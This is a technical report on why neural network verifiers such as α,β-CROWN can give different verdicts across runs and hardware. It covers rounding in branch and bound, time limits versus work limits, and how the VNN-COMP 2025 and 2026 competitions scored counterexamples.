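Splitting the input region can be less sensitive. Li and colleagues describe a "naive" rule that cuts the box across its longest edge. The edge lengths come from repeatedly halving the original box, so the order in which the GPU adds the network's terms does not affect the choice. Their "smart" rule multiplies each edge's length by the size of the corresponding slope in the linear lower bound and cuts where the product is largest. Bound propagation produces these slopes, so here too small differences can change the choice when two products are nearly equal. Li and colleagues often prefer the smart rule because it tends to improve the bounds faster.

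### Batches, β and pruning

In each round, the program splits a batch of unresolved subproblems and bounds all the halves together. MathWorks sets the maximum batch size to 64 by default, while Wang and colleagues used values between 8 and 4,096, depending on the network.

The batch size affects the order of the search, because a large batch includes subproblems that a small one would leave for later. It can also change the last digits of each bound. In the invented example, the first run bounds two halves in its second round, while the other run bounds four. In a larger search, a swap in one branch of the tree can therefore change the batch size, and with it the last digits of bounds in an unrelated branch.

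After a split on a neuron, the program has to make use of the fact that the neuron's input now has a known sign. β-CROWN does this with a Lagrange multiplier, a number β ≥ 0 that adds the new condition to the bound. Take the half of the worked example where x is at least zero. The ReLU outputs x, so f(x) = 0.5x + 0.3, but the program still computes the minimum over the whole box [−1, 1] and gets −0.2. Since −βx is never positive when x is at least zero, subtracting βx gives a function that lies at or below f there:

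f(x) ≥ (0.5 − β)x + 0.3.

The minimum over the box is now 0.3 − |0.5 − β|. β = 0 gives the same bound as before the split, any β from 0.2 to 0.8 is enough to prove this half, and β = 0.5 gives the exact minimum. β = 100 gives −99.2, which is still a valid lower bound but too loose to be useful.

The program tunes α and β together for a limited number of steps. MathWorks lists a default of 50, and Wang and colleagues used 20. By default, auto_LiRPA maximises the sum of the bounds over the whole batch, but each subproblem has its own α and β, so the sum does not couple the subproblems mathematically. If the program also tunes the intermediate bounds, the optimisation problem is no longer convex, and two runs that start almost identically may settle on different solutions.

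The program then prunes, or drops, every subproblem whose lower bound is above zero, because that bound proves the property there. It drops a subproblem with a bound of 0.00000001 but splits one with a bound of −0.00000001 again. If rounding causes an unnecessary split, the run only takes longer. Wrongly dropping a subproblem is riskier because the program never checks it again, so if rounding has pushed a slightly negative bound above zero, the final "holds" may be wrong.

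Some subproblems contain no inputs because their splits contradict each other. For these, optimising β pushes the limit towards infinity, and the program drops them as soon as the limit passes zero. Wang and colleagues note that a few optimisation steps don't always raise the limit past zero. The program then keeps splitting an empty subproblem, which wastes time but cannot hide a counterexample.

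Newer versions of the method may add more steps that depend on computed bounds. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes a GPU procedure that tightens bounds using linear constraints, often from bound propagation itself, and can considerably reduce the number of subproblems. When such a procedure shrinks the input box, its edge lengths also depend on computed bounds, so even the naive splitting rule can become sensitive to rounding.

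Settings also vary widely between benchmarks. A configuration file for a power-grid benchmark, Hugging Face's *GenBaB / ml4acopf /config.yaml*, sets 200 steps for the first α optimisation and a shortlist of 200 candidates, and turns off pruning during optimisation. The developers' file for ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, sets ten steps. Stability measured on one benchmark would therefore be a poor guide to stability on another.

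### Stopping and switches that depend on the clock

In the algorithm that Wang and colleagues published, the search ends when it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It also ends when the lower and upper bounds on the minimum of f are within a set tolerance of each other, or when the list of unresolved subproblems reaches a maximum length that depends on memory. A time limit also applies. A run can therefore return "unknown" because it needed too much memory, and a slightly worse series of splits may be enough to cause that.

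Elapsed time can also change the method during a run. When the program splits the input region, one setting makes it switch to stronger bounds and a different splitting rule after a set number of seconds, and another makes it start an attack after a set delay. Neither setting has any effect in an ordinary run with the defaults, because input splitting is off and MathWorks gives both default delays as 10⁸ seconds, which is more than three years.

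The developers did turn them on for ACAS Xu. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces their settings for the 2023 competition. The search starts with plain CROWN and the naive splitting rule, changes to α-CROWN and the smart rule after 20 seconds, and starts running adversarial attacks after 80 seconds. A question that takes 19 seconds on one GPU may take 21 on another, so the second run would finish with a different algorithm. It would also use the smart rule, which reacts to rounding differences that the naive rule ignores. ACAS Xu is a model for the kind of system that authorities certify, so a developer who copies these competition settings should check both delays.

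### Why a different path rarely means a different truth

In exact arithmetic, none of these variations can make a verdict false. Every α from 0 to 1 and every β of at least zero gives a correct lower bound, though it may be loose. The two halves of a split always cover the original subproblem, so a run that proves the property on every piece has proved it overall, whichever splits it chose. A counterexample is valid however the program found it. Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound, and note that this doesn't require the optimisation to converge. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not cover rounding errors in the verifier.

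This makes some changes of verdict much more worrying than others.

| Verdicts from two runs | Can both be correct in exact arithmetic? | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| "holds" and "unknown" | yes | looser limits, a different search tree, less time or memory |
| "violated" and "unknown" | yes | different starting points for the attack, a different search order, less time |
| "holds" and "violated" | no | rounding errors, a bug, or two runs that did not have the same question |

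When one run returns "holds" and another returns "violated", comparing their computed values can help distinguish rounding error from a bug. For a property of the form f(x) ≥ 0, the second run computed an output v < 0 at its counterexample, and the first run computed a lower bound L ≥ 0 for the subproblem that contains that counterexample. Without rounding errors, L could not exceed v, so if there is no bug, the gap L − v is no larger than the rounding errors in L and v combined.

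If L is 0.02 and v is −0.05, rounding would have to explain a gap of 0.07. That is implausible in single precision for a network whose values are all around 1, and an engineer should look for a bug or a mismatch between the files. If L is 0.0000001 and v is −0.0000002, rounding is the likely cause. Rounding errors can be much larger in a network where very large numbers cancel, so the gap has to be judged against the size of the numbers inside the network.

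By the same argument, a developer may rerun the verifier with new seeds until it returns "holds", as long as the lower limits are comfortably above zero. A proof remains valid however many attempts failed before it. Rerunning a statistical test in this way would be cheating, because enough attempts will eventually produce a favourable result by chance. A similar problem arises when the limits are close to zero, because repeated attempts make it more likely that one run will succeed through a favourable rounding error. The file should therefore include the smallest lower limit among the proved subproblems as well as the verdict.

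### Evidence from published runs

This literature does not establish how often α,β-CROWN's verdicts or search trees change between identical runs on one GPU. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report such a measurement, and the MathWorks and auto_LiRPA documentation gives no figures.

The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who ran the same verifier on CPUs and on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 GPU. They used 100 robustness questions for each of three small image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per question. The table shows the average number of search branches and, in brackets, the share of questions that timed out.

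| Processor | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CPU core | 7,886 (4%) | 2,750 (4%) | 41.12 (0%) |
| 4 CPU cores | 9,576 (4%) | 3,956 (4%) | 41.12 (0%) |
| 16 CPU cores | 10,271 (4%) | 4,087 (4%) | 41.12 (0%) |
| GPU | 208,018 (3%) | 116,913 (2%) | 41.12 (0%) |

For the Base and Wide networks, the averages include questions that reached the time limit, and a GPU processes far more branches in an hour than a CPU. This difference in speed probably explains most of the difference in the averages, and it would hide any effect of rounding on the search.

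The Deep network is more informative because every question finished. The average was 41.12 on all four setups, even though a question took 47 seconds on one CPU core and less than 6 on the GPU. CPUs and GPUs usually group their sums differently, so if tiny differences often changed the search tree, the averages would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places. However, these were easy questions with few chances for a near-tie, and equal averages don't prove that the trees were the same.

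A direct test would repeat each of the harder Base and Wide questions many times on a single GPU with the same seed and settings. It would stop every run after a fixed number of subproblems instead of after an hour, and compare the verdicts, the splits and the smallest limits.

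## How time limits turn speed differences into different verdicts

A verifier that runs out of time returns "unknown", so a small difference in speed can change the verdict. Even if a proof takes a fixed number of calculations, whether the verifier completes them in 100 seconds depends on the GPU model, its clock speed (which drops when the chip gets hot), what else the machine is doing and how long the software takes to start. König (2025) points out in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* that GPU verifiers use the full GPU for a single question, so a second job on the same card slows the first.

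A time limit cannot produce a false "holds", but an assessor who repeats a run may not get the proof the developer reported. The assessor may also be unable to tell whether the cause was a slow machine or a more serious problem.

### The competition's limits

In the 2025 verification competition, whoever proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each instance. Kaulen and colleagues report that the limits within one benchmark could total at most six hours, enough for 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. Each team chose one of three Amazon cloud machines with the same rental price. One had a V100 GPU and 8 virtual processor cores, another had an A10G GPU and 32 cores, and the third had 64 cores and no GPU. Their speeds can differ, so a verifier that spends most of its time on the GPU may reach the time limit on one machine and finish within it on another. All four teams that wanted a GPU, including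 α,β-CROWN's, picked the A10G, so the results don't show how many verdicts the V100 would have changed.

A program also uses some of its time to load libraries and prepare the GPU before it can start on the proof. To allow for this, the organisers ran every tool on trivial networks, took its shortest time as its overhead, and added that to its time limits. A tool whose shortest time was 8 seconds would get 108 seconds for a 100-second question. If it took 11 seconds to start on a later run, it would have only 97 seconds left for the proof.

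Unlike earlier competitions, the 2025 competition gave no bonus for speed, so a proof after 1 second earned the same points as one after 99 seconds, while a proof after 101 seconds earned none.

### How often two runs disagree

Suppose that the running time T for one question follows a normal distribution with a mean of 98 seconds and a standard deviation of 4.9 seconds, and that the limit is 100 seconds. Then

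P(T > 100) = 1 − Φ((100 − 98)/4.9) = 1 − Φ(0.41) ≈ 0.34,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Two independent runs disagree when exactly one of them times out, which has probability 2 × 0.34 × 0.66 ≈ 0.45. For a question that averages 60 seconds with the same spread, the limit is more than eight standard deviations away, and the chance of a timeout is less than one in 10¹⁵.

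The spread in this example is 5% of the mean. With the same relative spread and time limit, other questions would behave as follows.

| Mean time | Chance of a timeout | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 90 s | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 95 s | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 98 s | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 100 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 105 s | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 110 s | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 120 s | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 |

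Nearly all the inconsistent verdicts come from questions whose average running time is within about 10% of the limit. Raising the limit to 110 seconds would make the verdict consistent for the question that averages 98 seconds, but any question that averages 108 seconds would then finish on some runs and time out on others.

This also lets us estimate how many verdicts will change when someone repeats a whole benchmark. Two runs of the same question disagree when the limit falls between their running times. If running times are normally distributed, the average gap between two runs is 2/√π ≈ 1.13 standard deviations, or 5.6 seconds when the standard deviation is 5 seconds. If the benchmark has one question for every five seconds of mean running time near the limit, about one verdict will change, regardless of how many easy questions the benchmark contains.

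The estimate assumes the runs vary independently. But a GPU that is 10% slower makes every question take longer, so those that used to take between 91 and 100 seconds now time out.

### Repeating a software verification competition

The International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) applies the same kind of limit to tools that check ordinary C and Java programs. In 2023 it ran 52 tools on 24,391 problems, which took 1,114 days of processor time. A result counted only if the tool produced it within 900 seconds, and the organisers stopped the tool at about 960 seconds. For *Reproduction Report for SV-COMP 2023*, Gerhold and Hartmanns (2023) reran a selection of tools and categories on the organisers' own machines. They deliberately included close contests and a tool that combines several algorithms and so might behave unpredictably.

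Most scores changed slightly or not at all. In the category for concurrent programs, the tool UAutomizer went from 2,725 to 2,733 points and UTaipan from 2,607 to 2,613. In the Java category, JBMC dropped from 669 to 667. Gerhold and Hartmanns found that on some problems, UAutomizer produced an answer in one run, after the 900-second limit but before the final cut-off, and no answer in the other. On other problems, it ran out of time in one run and out of memory in the other. They attribute most of the small changes in score to problems that a tool barely solves or barely fails to solve.

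The ranking did not change, but it could have, because UAutomizer had started only 11 points ahead of its nearest rival and a gain or loss of 8 points is nearly as large. Gerhold and Hartmanns warn the organisers about the fairness of such close results. Their study is good evidence that timing noise on identical machines affects only a few borderline problems. It provides no evidence about different machines, and one of their reruns went wrong, probably because of a fault in the scripts, though they had not yet found the cause.

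Bajczi, Ádám and Micskei (*SV-COMP'25 Reproduction Report*, 2025) repeated the verification runs of all active participants in the 2025 competition and recalculated the scores and rankings. They found no serious fault in the competition's infrastructure, but several tools had problems that prevented others from reusing them or reproducing their results. Such a problem can affect every question, however far the tool's running time is from the time limit. Bajczi is in charge of reproducibility on the 2026 organising committee (Beyer and Strejček, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*).

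### When the amount of work varies

A normal distribution with a small spread is a reasonable model of run time for a program that does the same work on every run, but it can be badly wrong if the program's search path changes between runs.

The best-documented examples come from mixed-integer programming (MIP). A MIP solver looks for the best solution to a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it uses branch and bound, as neural network verifiers do. *When Solvers Get Moody* (2026) reports 100 runs of the solver SCIP on one problem, with only the random seed changed. Most runs took well under a minute, but 11 hit the four-hour time limit. The number of subproblems ranged from 2,837 to 3,794,640.

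Here the limit was more than 240 times as long as a typical run, yet two runs with different seeds would still disagree with probability 2 × 0.11 × 0.89 ≈ 0.20. An engineer who had seen only a few quick runs would have expected the same verdict every time. A short typical run time therefore doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, though we can't tell from one problem how common this behaviour is.

Performance variability in MIP solvers has causes similar to those in α,β-CROWN, where near-ties can send the search down different paths. At each step, a MIP solver solves a simplified problem in which integer variables can take fractional values. According to *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering* (2026), this problem may have several optimal states with the same bound, and the one the solver passes on can change the rest of the search. Lodi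 and Tramontani's *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* lists changing the computing platform and reordering the problem's rows or columns among the triggers. This variability can also affect α,β-CROWN directly, because it uses a MIP formulation for some smaller networks and needs the commercial solver Gurobi for certain benchmarks.

Determinism alone doesn't solve the problem. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) emphasises that even a sequential, deterministic program can vary greatly in performance, and gives an example in which reordering the constraints was enough to cause this. A deterministic solver that happens to be fast on one version of a file will be fast on it every time, but it may be slower if someone exports the same network again with its neurons in a different order.

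In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how common this is in program verification. They tested SMT solvers, which decide whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true at once. Many tools use these solvers to prove that code is correct. The team took 17,043 queries from six finished projects and made 60 variants of each query with each of three methods, by reordering its statements, renaming its variables or changing the solver's seed, none of which affects the query's meaning. They called a query unstable if, roughly, the solver proved between 5% and 95% of the variants within 60 seconds. With the newest version of the Z3 solver at the time, 2.6% of all the queries were unstable, as were 5.0% of those in the worst project.

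These figures leave out most cases like the 98-second question. Zhou and colleagues did not count a query as unstable if its successful variants took 48 seconds or more on average, since a little more time might have been enough for the rest. They also raised the limit to 150 seconds for two projects, and the share of unstable queries stayed about the same. For one of these projects, almost every query that was unstable with a limit of 30 seconds or more was still unstable with another minute. Part of the explanation, according to Shah, Zhou and colleagues (2025) in *Instability Track for SMT-COMP*, is that the solver gives up on many failed variants before the time limit and returns "unknown".

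Changing the seed was the least effective way to find unstable queries. In the worst project, 36.9% of the unstable queries were found only by reordering, and 3.9% only by reseeding. Updating Z3 from one version to another also made 285 stable queries unstable, and Zhou and colleagues traced 192 of these to two small edits that changed how the solver orders terms.

The available timings for neural network verifiers mostly compare runs on different questions. König tested eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers with 100 images each, using about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years. A developer can use a benchmark like this to judge which verifier is likely to be fast, but the example above needs the spread of times across repeated runs on one question. MIP researchers already have methods for measuring this spread. *When Solvers Get Moody* describes a protocol that solves 100 random reorderings of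 each problem and divides the standard deviation of the times by their mean. IBM's solver CPLEX has a built-in tool, described in *Evaluating variability*, that solves the same problem repeatedly with different seeds.

A developer could test a neural network verifier similarly by shuffling the neurons within each hidden layer, along with their weights. In exact arithmetic this leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the order of addition and can change how the verifier breaks ties. Given the Mariposa results, shuffling would probably be a harder test than changing the seed.

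### Limits that count work

A work limit stops the program after a set number of operations or iterations, so a busy machine takes longer but stops in the same place. Gurobi describes its solver as deterministic, even with several threads, when the model, parameters, computer and software version are the same. It lists the time limit as an exception and recommends a work limit instead. According to Gurobi's *WorkLimit* page, a work limit stops a given problem at exactly the same point every time on the same hardware with the same settings.

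The solver may continue past the limit to the next point where its state is deterministic, so the total it reports can be higher than the limit. A rerun that uses this total as its limit may do more work than the original. The certification file should therefore contain both the limit the developer set and the total.

Other vendors offer similar limits with different conditions:

- CPLEX counts "ticks". IBM's *deterministic time limit* page warns that the length of a tick may vary by platform, although the number of ticks per second stays roughly constant on one platform under the same load. Ticks don't include time spent in code that the user has plugged into the solver.
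- For the solver Xpress, FICO's *WORKLIMIT* page describes work as independent of hardware and platform, but whether a search is reproducible depends on a separate determinism setting. FICO guarantees the same outcome in deterministic mode only if nothing non-deterministic, such as a time limit, interrupts the run.

The search can differ between machines even when its limit is set in machine-independent units of work. If rounding leads two GPUs to split different neurons, a limit of a million units will stop them at different points in different search trees.

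In *adding rlimit resource limit facility* (2015), Bjorner introduced Z3's resource limit as a "platform and architecture independent method" for stopping the solver. Z3 adds to a counter at checkpoints in its main loops and stops when the counter passes the limit. Lopes (2020), in *Limit Z3 without timeouts*, cautions that the counter mixes operations from very different algorithms, so the same count can take very different amounts of time. Zhou and colleagues chose a limit in seconds for their study because such counters often miss part of the work and may change between versions. The *Resource limits* page for cvc5, another SMT solver, explains that its developers try to keep the count in line with the running time by giving each kind of event a weight, which users can adjust.

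A resource counter can miss much of a solver's work. Clang's static analyser, which searches C and C++ code for bugs, uses Z3 to filter out false alarms. In *Taming Z3 query times*, a developer of the analyser reports that some queries ran for over an hour while barely raising the resource counter. The developer therefore combined a resource limit with time limits of 300 milliseconds per query and 700 milliseconds per group of related bug reports. In a simulation with 471,489 groups, the new limits changed the outcome for 310, and the time limits caused 259 of those changes. Randomly varying every query time by up to 10% changed only one to four reports, which fits the idea that timing noise matters only near a limit.

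After the release, another developer found that repeating the same run reliably gave different bug reports, even on very small projects. The differences remained when the developer turned off the time limits but kept the resource limit, and disappeared only when all the new limits were off. Whatever the cause, a counter stops two runs at the same place only if they were identical up to that point, so a developer has to test the whole program rather than rely on the description of one setting.

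### What a GPU verifier would count

The closest existing model is cuOpt, NVIDIA's GPU-accelerated solver for mixed-integer programming (MIP). Its *MIP Settings* page describes work units as machine-independent, but describes the deterministic mode as experimental and does not guarantee identical results in every case. *B&B CPU determinism*, by the developer aliceb-nv (2026), explains that the program estimates work from memory operations and features of the problem. Each thread searches by itself until it has done a set amount of work, then waits for the others. The program sorts all their findings by work-unit timestamp before sharing them. In a ten-minute test, branch and bound found usable solutions to 167 problems in this mode and 174 without it. The mode switches off the solver's GPU heuristics, so it avoids the problem of making GPU computation deterministic, which a GPU verifier would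 have to solve.

In one respect α,β-CROWN is an easier case, because it already works in rounds, and the end of a round is a natural place to check a limit. Counting subproblems would be the simplest rule, but some need more optimisation steps than others. A better measure would be

work = sum over all rounds of (subproblems bounded × optimisation steps × operations per pass),

where a pass is one trip of the bounds through the network. The number of operations per pass depends on the network and the bounding method, so the program can calculate it in advance. With the default settings that MathWorks lists, a full batch of 64 subproblems gives 128 halves, and 50 steps for each make 6,400 passes per round. A limit of one million passes would allow 156 full rounds.

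The rest of the program would also have to stop using the clock. A developer using the competition settings for ACAS Xu would have to replace both delays in those settings with counts. Each call to Gurobi would need its own work limit, and the batch size could not depend on how much memory is free.

A limit on work instead of time removes the effect of machine speed, but rounding can still change the verdict. In the invented example with nearly tied neurons, the two runs needed five and seven subproblems, so a limit of six would give "holds" for one and "unknown" for the other, even on equally fast machines. Preventing this requires deterministic arithmetic, or a large enough gap between the work needed and the limit that a few extra splits don't matter.

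### Keeping the cost in hours under control

A work limit guarantees neither a price nor a finishing time, which is a problem for people who pay for computing by the hour or have deadlines. Gurobi says a work unit is very roughly one second on a single thread, but a sample log on its *PDHG on GPU (alpha release)* page shows 617.40 units in 29.93 seconds, or about 21 per second. The hour-long Z3 queries are a worse case, because a resource limit would hardly have limited their running time.

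A developer can combine the work limit with a generous time limit that voids any run that reaches it. If the work limit normally takes 100 seconds to reach, the time limit might be 1,000 seconds. A run that reaches the work limit returns "unknown", and a repeat on the same setup should do the same if everything else in the run is deterministic. If a run reaches the time limit instead, it has no verdict. The developer records the failure, looks for an overloaded machine or a kind of work that the work counter misses, and runs it again. A proof or counterexample found before either limit still stands.

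Records have to distinguish runs stopped by the work limit from runs stopped by the time limit. Gurobi returns a specific status code when the work limit ends a run. cuOpt lets a user set both limits and stops at whichever it reaches first, so a log that contains only "unknown" would not show whether the time limit ended the run. The time limit also has to be long enough that runs almost never reach it. Clang's limits of 300 and 700 milliseconds were so short that most of the changed outcomes came from the time limit rather than the counter.

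## Counterexamples that failed on other hardware in the 2025 competition

In VNN-COMP 2025, some counterexamples violated the property on the machine where the verifier found them but not on the scoring machine, which computed slightly different outputs. This happened even though a counterexample should be the easiest result to reproduce, since checking it takes only one run of the network on one input.

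The organisers had not encountered this problem in earlier competitions, and they discussed it only while preparing their report. They had presented the competition's results in July. In November, Wu (2025) announced in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a message to the community, that the organisers would publish two sets of results.

### Two sets of scores

The organisers don't know the right answer to most questions, so they rely on counterexamples to settle disagreements. If one verifier returns "violated" and another returns "holds", they run the network on the submitted input with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and ignore the output that the verifier recorded. For one set of scores, Kaulen and colleagues accepted a counterexample only if the recomputed output broke the property. For the other set, they also accepted counterexamples whose output fell short of breaking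 it by up to 10⁻⁶.

The table shows the main track, with the zero-tolerance figure before each arrow and the figure with tolerance after it.

| Tool | Score | Incorrect results | Credited "holds" | Credited "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 → 1600.0 | 0 → 0 | 1,493 → 1,493 | 1,082 → 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 → 1360.1 | 5 → 17 | 1,382 → 1,370 | 1,055 → 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 → 1218.5 | 0 → 2 | 1,074 → 1,072 | 1,018 → 1,018 |
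| CORA | 987.2 → 954.6 | 2 → 20 | 926 → 908 | 946 → 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 → 697.3 | 0 → 19 | 747 → 728 | 354 → 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 → 740.8 | 0 → 0 | 810 → 810 | 786 → 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 → 529.0 | 55 → 437 | 1,122 → 740 | 317 → 317 |

The tolerance changed 433 "holds" verdicts from correct to incorrect: 12 from NeuralSAT, 2 from PyRAT, 18 from CORA, 19 from NNV and 382 from SobolBox. Each tool's additional errors equal the number of credited "holds" verdicts it lost. Each change lowered the tool's score on that benchmark by 160 points, because the tool lost the 10 points for a correct answer and received a 150-point penalty.

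NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, and the rest of the ranking stayed the same. All 19 of NNV's new errors were on CIFAR100, a set of 200 image-classification questions, where its points fell from 1,900 to −1,140. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100, and a tool with negative points gets zero, so NNV's score there dropped from 100 to 0, as it would have with only 12 new errors. SobolBox made 382 new errors, but its total score fell by only 64 because they were all on one benchmark, where its score couldn't go below zero. The total score is therefore a poor measure of how many verdicts depended on the tolerance.

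### How a tolerance can penalise a correct proof

Suppose a property requires an output y to be at least zero. One verifier submits a counterexample where its GPU computed y = −0.0000003, but the scoring machine gets y = 0.0000002. With zero tolerance, the scoring machine's result isn't a violation, and a rival that returned "holds" keeps its points. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the organisers treat any y below 0.000001 as a violation, so they penalise the rival.

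The rival may well have been right. If the exact minimum of y over the whole region is 0.0000001, the property "y is always at least 0" holds and a proof of it is correct. The tolerance in effect changes the property to "y is always at least 0.000001", which is false in this case.

Most of the 433 verdicts were probably not correct proofs, though. SobolBox, which produced 382 of them, samples the network's outputs and returns "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV's method for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its 19 errors.

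Another 30 of the verdicts were almost certainly false. They came from SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers hid a counterexample in every question, so any "holds" verdict points to a bug in the verifier. With zero tolerance, NeuralSAT got credit for 12 "holds" verdicts and CORA for 18, but the tolerance exposed all 30. Kaulen and colleagues suggest using known answers directly in such cases, which would have caught these errors without any tolerance.

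That leaves PyRAT's two errors on MetaRoom, a benchmark about small camera movements. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds account for floating-point rounding, and it ran on a CPU in 2025. Of all the verdicts scored as errors, these two are the most likely to be correct proofs that were marked wrong because of the tolerance, but the published tables aren't enough to confirm this.

### What the tables leave unexplained

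The number of credited "violated" verdicts didn't change for any tool under the higher tolerance, which suggests that no counterexamples failed the strict check but passed the tolerant one.

The results for individual benchmarks suggest why. SafeNLP has 1,080 questions about classifying sentences. With zero tolerance, α,β-CROWN got credit for 647 "violated" verdicts and SobolBox for 795 "holds" verdicts. These add up to 1,442, so both tools got credit for contradictory answers on at least 362 questions. With the tolerance, SobolBox's figure drops to 413 and the sum no longer exceeds 1,080.

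The scoring program apparently gave a tool credit for a marginal counterexample in both sets of results, and used the strict check only to decide whether to penalise competing tools. This would explain the unchanged counts, but it conflicts with the written rule. That rule treats a disputed "violated" verdict as correct only if the counterexample is valid. Kaulen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

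It is also unclear how many of these cases were due to hardware. A counterexample can fail because its input lies slightly outside the permitted region. For example, if an input's upper limit is 0.3, rounding 0.3 to single precision gives a value slightly above the limit, which a strict check could reject on any machine. Verifiers often find counterexamples at the edge of the region, where this rounding matters. The organisers attribute the failures they found to rounding differences between machines, but they don't publish the margins or count the causes separately.

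### Why another machine computes another output

The most detailed study of differences between machines is *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023). It ran the same trained image classifiers on the same inputs on 75 platforms (64 CPU and 11 GPU), all with the same version of TensorFlow. A single model and input produced up to 26 different sets of output probabilities.

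Each CPU always repeated its own results, but together the CPUs produced between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the model. One cause was the width of their vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. A wider instruction divides a sum into more parts, which changes how the additions are grouped. The number of cores also mattered. Among the processors compared, two-core machines gave five different outputs, while machines with 16 or more cores gave three because each core's share of the work was too small for the widest instructions.

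The GPUs varied more. Every GPU platform gave outputs that no other platform matched, and 39 of 99 GPU results changed between runs on the same platform. Schlögl and colleagues traced this to the way TensorFlow chooses a method for each convolutional layer. Before the first run, it times every available method once on random data and picks the fastest. The methods round differently, and traffic on the machine's data connections can change which is fastest. On one P100 GPU, 33 fresh starts led to six different sequences of methods and four different outputs. A deterministic setting makes TensorFlow take the first available method instead, but different GPU models support different methods, so their outputs can still differ.

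These differences rarely changed the predicted label of an ordinary image, but Schlögl and colleagues had shown in earlier work that a deliberate search can find inputs that get different labels on different hardware. A verifier's attack also searches near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs, and if it stops as soon as it crosses that boundary, the counterexample will often be very close to it. Verifiers are therefore much more likely than ordinary users to encounter inputs whose results depend on the hardware.

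The counts of different outputs are for TensorFlow and can't be applied to the competition. There, α,β-CROWN searched for counterexamples with PyTorch on a GPU and the organisers checked them with ONNX Runtime, so the software differed as well as the hardware.

### Which computation should decide

Checking counterexamples with zero tolerance keeps the property as its author specified it, but the result then depends on one machine's rounding. On SoundnessBench, this let 30 false "holds" verdicts stand, the more dangerous kind of error for safety.

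A tolerance catches more of these errors but can cause correct proofs to be marked wrong, and a fixed tolerance suits some networks better than others. Between 1,024 and 2,048, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ makes no difference to outputs of that size. For outputs around 0.00001, the same tolerance is a tenth of the value. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking that someone else ran a network correctly, instead sets an acceptable range for each type of operation, using theoretical rounding bounds and measured errors. The organisers could derive a tolerance for each network in a similar way.

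Checking a counterexample in exact arithmetic would make the result independent of the hardware. A ReLU network only adds, multiplies and replaces negative numbers with zero, and every floating-point number is a fraction, so a program can compute the exact output for a given input. The fractions grow longer with each layer, but the program has to compute the output for only one input. Functions such as the sigmoid need guaranteed upper and lower bounds instead. This check suits verifiers that reason about exact arithmetic, but the deployed network may behave differently from the exact calculation.

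Whoever writes a verification question should therefore choose the arithmetic, which VNN-LIB has allowed since version 2.0. But declaring a type such as single precision doesn't fix the order of addition, and Roy and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what a network computes. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date.

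For a certification authority, checking a counterexample on the hardware and software that will run the network is more relevant than checking it on a competition's cloud machine. If an input breaks the property on the deployed system, the product has a fault, even if the property holds for that input in exact arithmetic. The developer should repeat the check after restarting the program, since it would have taken several starts to see all four outputs on the P100. The check can confirm faults but cannot prove that a property holds.

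A margin makes most of these disputes unnecessary. Suppose an engineer can guarantee that the output on every relevant machine is within δ of the exact value. Two machines can then differ by at most 2δ, so if one of them computes

y < −2δ,

the property fails on all of them. Similarly, a proof that the exact y is always greater than δ guarantees that y is positive on all of them. If δ is 0.000001, a counterexample with y = −0.00001 is safe to send to anyone, and the earlier one with y = −0.0000003 is not. Obtaining a margin may cost little, because the attack can keep lowering y after its first success. Kaulen and colleagues hope that their experience will encourage research on counterexamples that work across hardware.

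Requiring a margin of δ leaves some questions undecided, and a guaranteed δ may be much larger than the differences that occur in practice. A competition with this requirement would give no points for some genuine counterexamples. For certification this is reasonable, since an engineer who can neither prove nor refute a property with that margin has learned that the network operates very close to its limit.

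### The rule in 2026

For VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues treated earning credit for a counterexample separately from using it to refute a rival. The input must lie within the permitted region, with no tolerance. The organisers then compute the output with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU.

| Recomputed output | Points for the tool | Can it make a rival's "holds" incorrect? |
|---|---|---|
| breaks the property | 10 | yes |
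| misses by at most 10⁻⁴ | 10 | no |

The scoring program apparently did something similar in 2025 with zero tolerance, but the rule is now explicit. The output tolerance is a hundred times larger than in 2025, but it can no longer cause a correct proof to be scored as an error. The drawback is that two tools can still earn full points for contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise.

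Each counterexample is checked on the CPU of the cloud machine its team chose, so the checking hardware can differ between teams. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with 32 virtual cores and three used one with 64. Since Schlögl and colleagues found different outputs on different CPUs, the same borderline input could in principle refute a rival tool's result when one team submits it but not when another does. Running all checks on one CPU model would fix this.

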